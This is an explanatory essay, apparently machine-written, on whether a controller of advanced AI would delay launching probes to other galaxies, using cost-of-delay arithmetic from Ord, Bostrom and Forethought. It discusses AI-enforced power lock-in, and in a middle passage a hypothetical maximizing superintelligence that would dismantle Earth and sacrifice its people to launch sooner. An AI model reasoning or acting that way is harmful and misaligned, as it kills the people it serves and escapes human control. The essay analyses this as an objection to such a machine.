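# Whether the Small Cost of Delaying Cosmic Expansion Would Lead a Controller of Advanced AI to Wait

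## The choice between expanding at once and waiting

Cosmic expansion here means sending self-replicating probes or settlers to other stars and galaxies, not the expansion of space itself. Nobody can send such probes yet, but some philosophers who study the long-term future think that advanced AI could make it possible this century. They also think that one government, company, person or AI system might by then have enough power to decide alone when to launch them. Whoever had that power could launch as soon as the probes were ready, or first spend years or centuries working out how the resources of space should be used.

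The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that delaying expansion by a year would put only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe out of reach. An impartial maximizer is an agent that wants as much value as possible, regardless of who has it or when it occurs, and for whom twice the resources, well used, is about twice as good. Such an agent would accept a loss that small for almost any improvement in the outcome. The people or machines who end up in charge might not. They may want other things, and a delay may have drawbacks unrelated to the loss of galaxies.

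### The controller

A controller here is a person, group or AI system with lasting, effectively unchallenged power over the use of space resources. William MacAskill, a philosopher who has worked closely with Ord, describes one way a controller could arise. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) was written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his scenario, AI as capable as people speeds up research, including research on AI itself, and capabilities grow so fast that the leading country or coalition turns a small lead into a decisive one.

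The winner can then keep power in ways no earlier ruler could. It can write a constitution, train an AI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AI command of robot soldiers and police. It can store copies of the AI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions have kept the same goals. A human ruler could also use medicine that stops ageing, and could design the next generation of beings to approve of the regime.

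Expansion into space might become possible soon afterwards. Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each craft would carry an AI and tiny general-purpose robots, which would build industry on arrival.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objected that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Hanson is questioning whether a controller will ever exist, and the question of when to expand arises only if one does.

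The supposition that the controller has no serious human rival removes one reason to hurry. If several powers were competing, each would have to launch early or let the others settle the stars first, and a late starter might never catch up if a settled star system is much easier to defend than to conquer.

### What a controller can postpone

"Waiting" can mean postponing the launch of probes, the use of resources the probes have already claimed, or the final decision about values. Much of the disagreement over whether a controller should wait comes from failing to distinguish these meanings.

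Postponing the launch puts some galaxies out of reach, but a controller with no doubts about its values could still have practical reasons to wait, such as developing better engines. Ord points out that a year's delay would make up for the lost galaxies if it made the spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or raised the chance of a successful launch by as much.

A controller could instead launch at once and postpone using what it claims. A probe would reach a star, build only what it needed to hold the place, and stop. This delay would still waste some of the star's fuel, which would keep burning, but the probe would have reached the star's galaxy before cosmic expansion carried it out of range. The spacecraft Forethought describes suit this plan because one of the first things they would build is an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions from home.

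The final decision about values is the commitment to one view of what the resources should ultimately serve, such as as much happiness as possible, a great variety of ways of life, or the preservation of lifeless worlds as they are. A controller could settle and even use the nearer stars while leaving this decision open for most of what it holds. One way to do so is to have major new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless renewed, as Forethought's companion essay *How to Make the Future Better* recommends. The essay also proposes delaying widespread space settlement itself, for instance through treaty clauses that make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

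The choices affect one another. Sending settlers who govern themselves and can defend their star decides part of the question about values, even if the controller meant to leave it open, while sending a machine that holds the star and follows orders decides much less of it.

None of these delays requires anyone on Earth to go without medicine, wealth or comfort. The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a controller could leave every other star alone and still run a society far richer than any today. Delaying expansion is easy to confuse with delaying AI itself, which could hold back these benefits.

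The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He supposed that they have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 years with the medicine it could bring. On those figures, launching superintelligence immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent. Some 170,000 people die every day, so postponing such medicine would do great harm to people now alive. But the controller already has the AI, so it can use it to cure the sick this year and still wait five hundred years to send probes.

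### Reflection and lock-in

Reflection here means a period spent working out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The best-known proposal is the "long reflection", which Ord and MacAskill have promoted. MacAskill describes it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable state of the world in which people are safe from calamity and debate the nature of the good life to work out what the most flourishing society would be. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then reflect, and only then start arranging the universe.

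*Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online reference work, lists estimates of the time needed for reflection that range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years, which MacAskill once floated. AI may shorten all of them. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on Substack, argues that AI-assisted thinking might at some point achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", a broader idea of a society that is on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like.

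The people who proposed the long reflection imagined a whole civilisation debating, which a controller reflecting alone would not reproduce. Forethought observes that moral progress often depends on open debate and on pressure to justify one's views, and a dictator is free to avoid both. A decade of open debate could therefore produce more moral progress than a thousand years of solitary thought by someone whom nobody dares contradict.

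The reason to reflect before expanding is the danger of lock-in, a choice of values or institutions that later decision-makers cannot undo. A clear case would be a fleet of probes with a fixed goal, already too far away for a new signal to reach. Forethought prefers a looser definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has become much smaller. This also covers a ruler who could change course at any time but never will. By that standard, the arrival of a controller is already a lock-in of sorts, because the future then depends on what one agent is willing to reconsider.

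Keeping the future open may require locking some things in. In passages of *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes, MacAskill says a society has to fix some institutions and ideas in place to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. A controller that wants time to think also needs to fix some things in place, at least to stop its own subordinates from launching early.

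### The region within reach

The affectable universe is the region that anything leaving Earth now, at up to light speed, could ever reach. It is finite because the expansion of space is speeding up. Ord compares galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band, which move apart when measured with an ordinary ruler but keep their positions on the band. Comoving distance is measured on a grid that stretches with space in the same way, so galaxies keep roughly fixed positions on it. By convention, comoving distance equals ordinary distance today.

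A ray of light sent across the grid today covers one light year of it in the first year. Later each square of the grid is wider, so a year of travel takes the ray past fewer galaxies, and eventually past hardly any. In total, the ray will cover about 16.5 billion light years of the grid, which is the present radius of the affectable universe. That region contains some 20 billion galaxies, fewer than one in twenty of those that astronomers can observe in principle. A ray that leaves a year later misses the first year, when it would have covered the most ground, and ends up about one light year short. Delay therefore shrinks the region from the outside, slowly at first.

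Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together even as space expands, so those few dozen galaxies will stay within reach however long a controller waits.

### The argument and where its critics leave it

The reasoning in favour of waiting goes back at least to a 2003 paper by Bostrom, and it has five premises.

1. (Small loss) A delay of years or centuries puts only a tiny fraction of the reachable resources out of reach.
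2. (Proportion) The value of the result is roughly proportional to the resources well used, so losing a tiny fraction of the resources loses a tiny fraction of the value.
3. (Neutrality) It makes no difference in itself when the value occurs or who enjoys it.
4. (Improvement) Waiting probably makes the result better, and by more than that tiny fraction.
5. (Safety) Little else is lost in the meantime.
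6. Therefore the controller should wait.

Small loss, Proportion and Neutrality together determine how much value a delay loses. Under Improvement, the delay also brings a benefit, and under Safety, it causes no further losses. An impartial maximizer accepts Proportion and Neutrality by definition, so for such an agent only the other three are open to dispute.

Few people dispute that the loss from delay would be small. That claim depends on the standard cosmological model, and Ord notes that a replacement model without accelerating expansion would require a new analysis.

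A controller with satiable preferences, meaning ones that limited resources can fully or nearly satisfy, rejects Proportion, but that alone gives them no reason to hurry. If one galaxy is as good to them as twenty billion, losing a few at the edge doesn't matter, and neither does getting the distant ones right. They then have no strong reason either to wait or to expand at once, so habit, prestige or a passing enthusiasm could decide.

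A controller would not be neutral about timing if they wanted to see the results in person, or if they cared chiefly about a particular family, nation or generation. A mortal ruler of seventy could live to see a worse universe next year but not a better one in a thousand years, and so would not treat the two as different amounts of the same good.

Improvement is attractive because serious moral theories disagree widely about the value of the same future. *For A Deep Reflection* contrasts totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with critical-level views, which count only the welfare above some threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. If a trillion minds each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, the world's value is plus one trillion under totalism and minus one trillion under the critical-level view. A controller that filled the galaxies based on the wrong theory would lose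 far more than it could by waiting a few centuries.

Hanson doubts the premise. He sees little sign that expert deliberation has been a large force in changing values so far, and expects little more from it in future. *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a different worry, that lack of time to think may not be humanity's main problem, in which case more time will not be enough to fix what is wrong. Such doubts have to be very strong to defeat the premise, because the loss from delay is so small that even a faint chance of a modest improvement outweighs it. A critic therefore has to hold that waiting does no good at all, or that it does harm.

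People who would expand at once and decide later can accept that reflection improves the result while denying that the launch has to wait for it. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* took roughly this line in a reply. The reader favoured moral reflection alongside expansion but opposed any that would delay it much, partly on the grounds that long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against the world. If probes really can hold a galaxy and wait for instructions, postponing the decision about values provides the full benefit of reflection, and postponing the launch as well adds nothing.

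The same reader's first objection was that everyone might die during the reflection. This is a denial of Safety, which could also fail if the controller were overthrown or came to want something worse. Hanson denies Safety because he thinks a central power strong enough to impose a long reflection on everyone else would also be strong enough to freeze values permanently, which the reflection was supposed to prevent. The critics whom *Long reflection* cites add that making the world safe enough to reflect in would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global governance and space settlement, which were supposed to wait until after the reflection.

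## The case that an impartial maximizer would wait

The argument for waiting grew out of a calculation that seems to favour hurrying. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live on the starlight that now falls on empty space. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has about 10¹³ stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If the right computation is enough to produce a mind, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

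For readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind, Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives. He declined to rely on Milan Ćirković's far higher estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century because it assumed that people could put all the energy now going to waste to good use, which no known technology comes close to making possible.

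On these figures, someone who brought settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, at least by utilitarian standards. But a civilisation can also fail to settle the supercluster at all, so Bostrom gave priority to reducing existential risks, which he defines as those that threaten to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

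He does not spell out the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the resources would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of that time. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point increases the expected value by at least 1 per cent, and usually more. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord gives the example of raising the chance from 80 to 81 per cent, which increases the expected value by 1.25 per cent. The loss from delay is even smaller when measured in galaxies, because on Ord's figures the affectable universe takes 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent.

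Bostrom was writing for people choosing between faster and safer technology. A controller deciding when to launch may already have dealt with the dangers he had in mind, such as extinction. But it could still cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, by committing every galaxy to a mistaken idea of what is valuable. Ord suggests that a future counts as such a catastrophe if it is worth no more than about a tenth of what it might have been. Reflection that made this mistake less likely would reduce existential risk, so it could justify a delay just as any other safety measure could.

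A controller doesn't have to be a utilitarian to accept the reasoning. Bostrom allows that value may lie in friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness. His argument requires only something close to the premises of Proportion and Neutrality, and he thinks the conclusion still holds if both are weakened somewhat.

### Why the fraction matters

Bostrom's two estimates, 10²⁹ and 10¹³ lives a second, differ by a factor of 10¹⁶ but lead to the same advice. Changing the number of lives at stake changes the controller's losses and gains from waiting in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

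Suppose a controller has a 90 per cent chance of using the resources well if it launches now, and a delay would raise that to 91 per cent but put one ten-millionth of the resources out of reach. Let V be the value of everything now within reach if it is used well, and assume that resources used badly are worth nothing. Launching now has an expected value of 0.90 × V, and waiting has an expected value of 0.91 × 0.9999999 × V. Waiting has the higher expected value for any positive V. If the delay forgoes 10⁴⁰ lives, the better odds add about 10⁴⁵ lives in expectation.

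Ord reaches the same result more generally. He plots humanity's value over time as a curve, so the area under it is the value of the whole future, and asks how much various changes would add to that area. The future's duration is one of the largest unknowns, but it often cancels out when he compares two changes, so he only has to compare percentages. If humanity spends most of its time at a high plateau, then reaching every stage a year earlier in a million-year future is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of surviving the near term. He thinks the improvement in the odds is much easier to achieve.

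A one-year delay loses a year of the future only if something outside human control fixes when the future ends. If humanity were going to destroy itself with some later invention, a delay that postponed the invention by a year would also postpone the end by a year, and no good years would be lost. But galaxies recede and stars burn out whatever humanity does, so delaying cosmic expansion does lose something. The yearly loss is so small a fraction of the whole, however, that Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejected what he called "a grand strategy of haste".

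Some people nevertheless take the absolute numbers as a reason to rush. A superintelligence instructed to create as much value as possible from the energy within reach would forgo 10²⁹ lives for each second it delayed. A delay of 10⁻¹⁹ seconds would forgo ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Asking those people for their consent, or even moving them out of the way, would therefore lose vastly more lives than it spared. So it seems the superintelligence should take the Earth apart at once if doing so would speed up the launch.

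In this scenario the machine weighs the lives forgone through delay against the welfare of people on Earth, which does not grow with the size of the universe. V now appears on only one side, so it does not cancel, and its absolute size matters. An impartial maximizer that was sure of its theory and its plans would sacrifice eight billion people to start expanding a fraction of a second sooner. This is a serious objection to giving such a machine control of an inhabited planet.

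It is much less of a reason for the maximizer to hurry. Haste could also affect how well billions of other galaxies turn out, so the loss from waiting and the possible gain are again both fractions of V. If the machine spent a year checking whether it had understood its instructions, or whether consent matters more than it supposed, it would lose one part in five billion of what it wants. It should spend the year if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the check would save the whole project from being worthless. The people on Earth would then get their reprieve, but only as a side effect of the check.

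### A rule for deciding when to wait

All of this fits into one condition. A controller should wait T years rather than launch now if

(1 + g) × e^(−(λ + h + δ)T) > 1

Here g is the proportional improvement in the eventual result from waiting. The other three letters are yearly rates that count against waiting. λ is the rate at which resources are lost, h is the hazard rate (the extra chance each year, caused by waiting, that the whole prospect is lost), and δ is the discount rate, at which the controller cares less about later results. The number e is about 2.718, and the exponential compounds the three rates over T years. When the combined rate times T is small, the fraction of value the controller loses by waiting is almost exactly that product.

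An impartial maximizer does not discount, so δ is zero. Setting h at zero as well assumes that nothing else could go wrong during the wait. With λ at one in five billion, a 500-year delay then loses 500 parts in five billion, or one part in ten million. Waiting is worthwhile if the expected gain is larger than that. The table applies this rule to other delays, with the losses for a million years or more taken from Ord's calculations.

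| Delay | Share of resources lost | Gain that would repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 500 years | 1 part in 10 million | 1 part in 10 million |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | about 25% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% | about 400% |

To see how large g might be, suppose a controller thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of being right about what is valuable, and that if it is wrong, the future it builds will be worth a tenth as much. The expected value of launching now is 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.1), or 0.64 of the ideal. If 500 years of reflection raised its chance of being right by just one percentage point, the expected value would rise to 0.649, a gain of 1.4 per cent. That is about 140,000 times the loss from the delay. Even if reflection had only a one in a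 hundred chance of achieving this improvement, and otherwise changed nothing, the expected gain would still be about 1,400 times the loss.

By the same arithmetic, a small chance of harm matters as much as a small chance of improvement. The gain g is an average over everything that reflection might do, including leading the controller into some elaborate error or making it more callous. If 500 years of thought would make the result even slightly worse on balance, the controller should launch under this rule. Nobody could estimate g to within one part in ten million, so in practice the galaxies lost by waiting will hardly ever settle the question. The controller has to judge whether waiting would make things better or worse, and a remote chance of improvement can't justify waiting when there is an equally remote chance of harm.

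A controller that passes the test once will often pass it again 500 years later, so it might never launch. It should launch when another year of waiting would improve the expected result by less than the delay would reduce it. Bostrom's 2026 paper describes a model by Binder (2021) with the same structure, in which the best time to launch superintelligence is when the proportional rate at which its safety improves equals the background hazard of going without it. For the controller in the base case, the threshold is an improvement of one part in five billion a year.

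That threshold permits a long wait but not an endless one. Suppose that reflection could eventually improve the result by 10 per cent, and that each century of it achieved half of the remaining improvement. The best time to launch would be after about 2,200 years, by which time roughly four parts in ten million of the resources would be lost. If reflection could improve the result by only 1 per cent, the best wait would still be about 1,800 years. Adding a hazard of one in ten thousand a year to the first case would cut the wait to about 270 years, so the best wait is much more sensitive to the hazard, h, than to the size of the benefit.

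According to Ord, a delay could be worthwhile if it led to faster spacecraft, better odds of a successful launch, or improvements in what the civilisation does in each galaxy it reaches. The value of the result is roughly the number of galaxies reached, times the chance of success, times the value achieved in each galaxy, so a controller can combine small gains of different kinds. It can even accept a slower spacecraft if that spacecraft is sufficiently safer.

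### Waiting for faster probes

Better engines alone could justify a very long wait. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a probe around a self-replicating machine weighing 30 grams. A fixed launcher, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, would accelerate the probe, so it would need to carry fuel only for braking. Braking fuel would still severely limit its speed, because the amount needed rises very steeply the faster the probe travels. A probe that relied on nuclear fission to brake from 99 per cent of light speed would have to set out with more mass than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each kind of rocket to a speed from which it could reasonably stop.

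| Rocket used for braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Farthest reach (comoving) | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

These totals include only bright galaxies, so they are not comparable with Ord's 20 billion, but the argument here depends only on the ratios between them. Replacing fission with fusion multiplies the number of reachable galaxies by more than six, and replacing fusion with antimatter multiplies it again by more than five. On Ord's figures, a controller that took ten billion years to move from fusion to antimatter would lose about 80 per cent of the galaxies but still reach roughly as many as if it had left immediately with fusion.

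Small improvements also make up for long delays. A probe that stops along the way to regain its speed can reach a distance proportional to that speed, so the volume it can reach grows with the cube of the speed. Going 0.1 per cent faster would put about 0.3 per cent more galaxies within reach, around fifteen times as many as a million years of delay would lose.

Better planning can extend a probe's reach as much as better engines can. The probes in the table accelerate once and then coast, while the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light would reach 86 per cent farther if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again. A controller that launched before working this out would lose far more than it could by thinking for a few centuries. An impartial maximizer should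 take as long as the engineering requires and then travel as fast as it can.

Sandberg also gives a condition for when a later, faster ship overtakes an earlier one. A ship that travels a distance L at speed v₁ takes L/v₁ to arrive. One that leaves after a delay d and travels at a higher speed v₂ takes d + L/v₂, counting from the first launch. The later ship arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

with distances in light years, speeds as fractions of light speed and delays in years. Over a billion light years, improving from 0.990 to 0.991 of light speed saves about a million years of travel, so it repays a delay of up to about a million years. Near light speed, an improvement of one part in a billion repays about one year.

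The formula measures time of arrival, which an impartial maximizer cares about only because stars burn fuel in the meantime. It also leaves out the expansion of space. If the controller cares about how many galaxies it can reach, the same improvement from 0.990 to 0.991 is worth more, because it adds 0.3 per cent to the volume within reach. At Ord's rate of loss, that gain would offset about 15 million years of delay.

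For short trips, waiting soon stops being worthwhile. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* discusses the suspicion that any probe will eventually be overtaken by a later, better-equipped one.

That 2011 paper adds that progress and the limit on speed together create a best launch date, after which waiting no longer gets anyone there sooner. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller 2017) calculates that date. From the first steam locomotive in 1804 to the Voyager 1 spacecraft, top speeds doubled about every 15 years. If that continued, a crew facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. But if the journey would already take less than about 22 years, waiting could not make the crew arrive sooner. Trips between galaxies take millions or billions of years, so a crew could wait correspondingly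 longer and still arrive sooner than if it left now.

Even there, the gains run out as probes approach the speed of light. A controller that can already travel at 99 per cent of light speed could save at most about ten million years on a trip of a billion light years by going faster. The practical speed limit may be lower than the speed of light. Sandberg calculates that collisions with the thin gas between the stars would heat a one-metre cube travelling at about 99.7 per cent of light speed to the melting point of iron, although a long, thin probe could go faster.

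The prospect of faster probes is also a weaker reason to keep every probe at home than it appears from these numbers. A controller could launch slow probes now and faster ones later, which would overtake them. Sandberg argues that a civilisation should settle nearby systems early even without competitors, because their resources would help it launch faster probes at distant targets. In one of his examples, a group limited to 55 per cent of light speed would need 361 years to reach a destination 200 light years away. If it first gathered energy from its neighbourhood and then travelled faster, it could arrive after 214 years. So the prospect of better engines justifies holding back the long-range fleet only if an early launch would use up something the later one needs, or would commit the controller to something it might regret.

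### When a maximizer has nothing to wait for

Even if delay loses little, it is worthwhile only if it brings some improvement. With g at zero, the left side of the rule is below 1 for every positive T, however small λ is. A controller that expects no improvement from waiting should therefore launch at once, because it would lose about three galaxies for each year it waited and gain nothing in return.

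A controller that was merely confident in its values would still gain by waiting. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance that its values were so wrong that the future it planned would be worthless, and 500 years of reflection had an even chance of catching the mistake, the expected gain would be five parts in ten million of the future's value. That is five times the cost of the delay. A human ruler's claim to be more certain than that about the purpose of the universe would be hard to take seriously.

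An AI could be in that position without claiming to be sure of anything. Suppose its goal is to make as many copies as possible of one particular structure. It may be unsure how to build them quickly or how to protect them, and it would wait to work this out if the answers were worth more than the galaxies it would lose by waiting. But it would not wonder whether the copies were worth making, because it judges every possible future by how many copies there are, so it would gain nothing from moral reflection. It is still an impartial maximizer whose only measure of value is the number of copies. It would launch its probes once they were as fast and reliable as it could make them.

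## Why personal, mortal or near-term aims escape the argument

A controller can accept that a 500-year delay loses only one ten-millionth of the resources within reach and still see no point in waiting, because the delay may bring them nothing they want. Someone who would be satisfied with one solar system rejects the premise of Proportion, and someone who cares only about their own lifetime or the near future rejects Neutrality.

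### Wants that one solar system can satisfy

Economists describe how quickly a want fills up with a utility function, a rule that converts an amount of resources into an amount of satisfaction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper that weighs the riches AI might bring against the risk of human extinction, uses a standard family of these functions:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption, in units chosen so that utility is zero at C = 1, and θ (theta) sets how quickly the utility of extra consumption falls. At θ = 0, utility rises linearly with consumption. At θ = 1, utility is the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how rivals might share a much larger stock of resources, recommends this logarithmic scale for large quantities. Above θ = 1, utility stays below 1/(θ − 1), however large C becomes.

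To apply this to a controller, let C = 1 be the power that a resident of a rich country uses today, about 10 kilowatts. The Sun's total output is then about 4 × 10²². *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) puts the number of stars in the affectable universe at 10²². If they were all like the Sun, C for the region would be about 4 × 10⁴⁴.

| | Linear (θ = 0) | Logarithmic (θ = 1) | Bounded (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
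| Share of all attainable utility that the Sun alone provides | 1 part in 10²² | about 51% | all but 3 parts in 10²³ |
| Loss from a 500-year delay | 1 part in 10 million | 1 part in a billion | 3 parts in 10⁵² |
| Gain if reflection makes all resources 10% more useful | 10% | 0.09% | 2 parts in 10⁴⁶ |

In every column the gain is about a million times the loss. A delay and an improvement both change the effective amount of resources, and anyone who prefers more to less would give up a ten-millionth of them to make the rest 10 per cent more useful. The delay is therefore still worthwhile for a controller with satiable wants, but satiability makes both the gain and the loss tiny compared with everything else in the controller's life.

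That gain is tiny, as shown by how much added yearly risk of losing everything each controller would accept for it. Over 500 years, the linear controller would accept about 1 in 5,000 a year and the logarithmic one about 1 in 500,000. The bounded controller would accept practically none, and even a minor inconvenience would outweigh everything they could gain from reflection on the distant galaxies. They might still gain from learning to use their own solar system better, but they can do that whether or not any probes have left.

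In the logarithmic column, the galaxies still matter, which may surprise readers who think of logarithmic utility as a kind of satiation. The Sun's output is 22 powers of ten above one comfortable life, and the whole affectable universe is another 22 powers of ten above that, so a controller who has only the Sun has gained about half the utility available. The galaxies become negligible only if the utility function has a ceiling.

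*The Economics of p(doom)* assumes such a ceiling for a benevolent planner who acts for everyone. It adds that a few people with unusually little aversion to risk may in fact make the decision to deploy transformative AI, a situation that a θ of 1 or less would partly represent. The same caution applies to space, because a controller is one person or a small group, probably an unusual one, whose θ may be far from the average citizen's.

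In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked how much astronomical resources would benefit people alive today. He observed that the benefit of extra wealth falls off quickly once basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But he doubted that this would hold for people with advanced technology. They could use the resources to greatly expand their minds and to live for perhaps billions of subjective years, and he saw no clear reason why the value of either should fall off sharply above some level.

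Physics supports part of that doubt. A person can keep using fuel more or less indefinitely, so someone who wants to live longer has a use for more stars. But it is harder to use more galaxies to build a bigger mind. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a thought that had to cross it would take about 100,000 years. An enhanced person might therefore want a large store of fuel near home but have little use for a galaxy a billion light years away, unless they were content for a copy of themselves to enjoy it.

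Some selfish aims might not escape the argument. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* accepts that self-interested wants are usually satisfied quickly but points out that they need not be. Someone might value 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies as others collect coins, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Others might want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and choose between filling it with simulations of themselves and creating something that everyone values. The value of each option grows in direct proportion to its size. A controller who valued simulations of themselves in that way, and did not mind when they ran, would be selfish but would still face the same calculation as an impartial maximizer, and would wait if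 waiting meant more or better copies.

A ceiling on value doesn't guarantee indifference either. MacAskill distinguishes a limit on the value of the whole universe from a limit on the difference that humanity makes. The whole universe is probably vastly larger than the part we can reach, and even a curve that flattens out is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. So a controller who wanted the universe as a whole to contain beauty, up to some ceiling, would treat the reachable galaxies almost as a linear maximizer does. The controller would be satisfied with resources close to home only if they counted just what they add or enjoy themselves.

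Further harms can also matter after further benefits have stopped mattering. MacAskill considers a view on which a good future for the solar system alone achieves more than half of all possible good, and harms count separately on an equally steep scale. If humanity filled all 10²² stars and used one part in 10²² of the resources for something terrible, that solar system's worth of harm would cancel more than half of the attainable value. A controller with this outlook wants nothing from distant galaxies but cares a great deal about preventing torture there, so they have a strong reason to find out what settlers would do before letting any go.

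Most people probably have mixed wants, and the argument for waiting applies to them. Forethought reasons that once someone is rich enough, their personal wants are nearly satisfied, so even a weak wish to do good decides what happens to the rest of their wealth. Suppose a controller values the galaxies, used well, at 1 per cent of what they value their life at home. A 10 per cent improvement in the galaxies is then worth 0.1 per cent of that life, which is far more than they lose by the delay, so they should wait. The weakness of their concern matters only if waiting endangers the home system, and over 500 years they would accept an added risk to it of about two in a million a year. Forethought also says that the want that takes over, being slower to satisfy, need not be a moral one, so it could be the wish for the shrines.

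A controller without such a desire may never launch anything. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that advanced societies and AIs may gain too little from extra resources to have an incentive to colonise entire galaxies, which could explain why astronomers have found no trace of alien civilisations.

### Aims that end with the controller

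Mortality gives a controller a reason to hurry if they value only what they will live to see. It is not a reason in itself, since a dying parent can care very much what becomes of the children. A controller who values only what they will live to see discounts every later result by the chance of dying first. If the yearly risk of death is constant, a life expectancy of L years means a discount rate of 1/L, and the chance of surviving a wait of T years is e^(−T/L).

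Suppose waiting 500 years would improve the result by 10 per cent. A controller with a life expectancy of 40 years has about 4 chances in a million of living to see it, and even that is too high, because the formula ignores ageing. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the chance is about 70 per cent. Multiplying 0.70 by 1.1 gives 0.77, so this controller would still expect almost a quarter less from waiting than from launching now.

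If reflection would improve the result by a fraction g, the longest worthwhile wait is L × ln(1 + g), where L is life expectancy and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10 per cent gain, that is about 133 years with the longer life expectancy and just under four years with the shorter one. Reflection would have to improve the result by 43 per cent to make a 500-year wait worthwhile for someone who expects to live 1,400 years.

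If AI could do centuries' worth of moral thinking in three years, however, even a controller with an ordinary lifespan could gain by waiting for it, because the wait would be shorter than four years. Better medicine could also justify longer waits by extending life. The life expectancy of 1,400 years in Bostrom's 2026 paper assumes that everyone's risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, mostly from accidents and violence. It leaves out the possibility of copying minds into computers and keeping backups. At a life expectancy of 5,200 years, the 500-year wait would break even. At a million years, the same 10 per cent gain would justify waiting 95,000 years.

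All this assumes that the controller could live to see what the probes achieve. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away. Someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a less than 1 in 10^700 chance of living 2.5 million years. Travelling with the probes at 99 per cent of light speed would slow their ageing by a factor of seven, which is far too little. A controller who cares only about what they will witness therefore has a stake in the nearer stars of the Milky Way but, unless medicine extends life expectancy far beyond 1,400 years, not in the billions of other galaxies that account for almost all the value an impartial maximizer counts.

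Bostrom examined a moral version of this outlook in 2003. On a "person-affecting" view, people's obligations are mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway, and it is no loss if a possible person never exists. A 500-year delay would change who is born, so on this view it would make no particular future settler worse off.

Bostrom argued that if nobody now alive would ever benefit from space resources, extinction would be bad chiefly because it would cut some 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a huge disaster, but roughly the same size as world poverty or disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. However, because people forecast technology so badly, he thought it rash to assume less than about a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy those resources. If the benefit to each person is astronomical, a 1 per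 cent chance of it is also astronomically valuable.

A total utilitarian, who counts all possible lives, should always put safety before speed. But someone who holds the person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age during the delay.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom worked out the balance between speed and safety in launching superintelligence. His results apply only partly to settling space.

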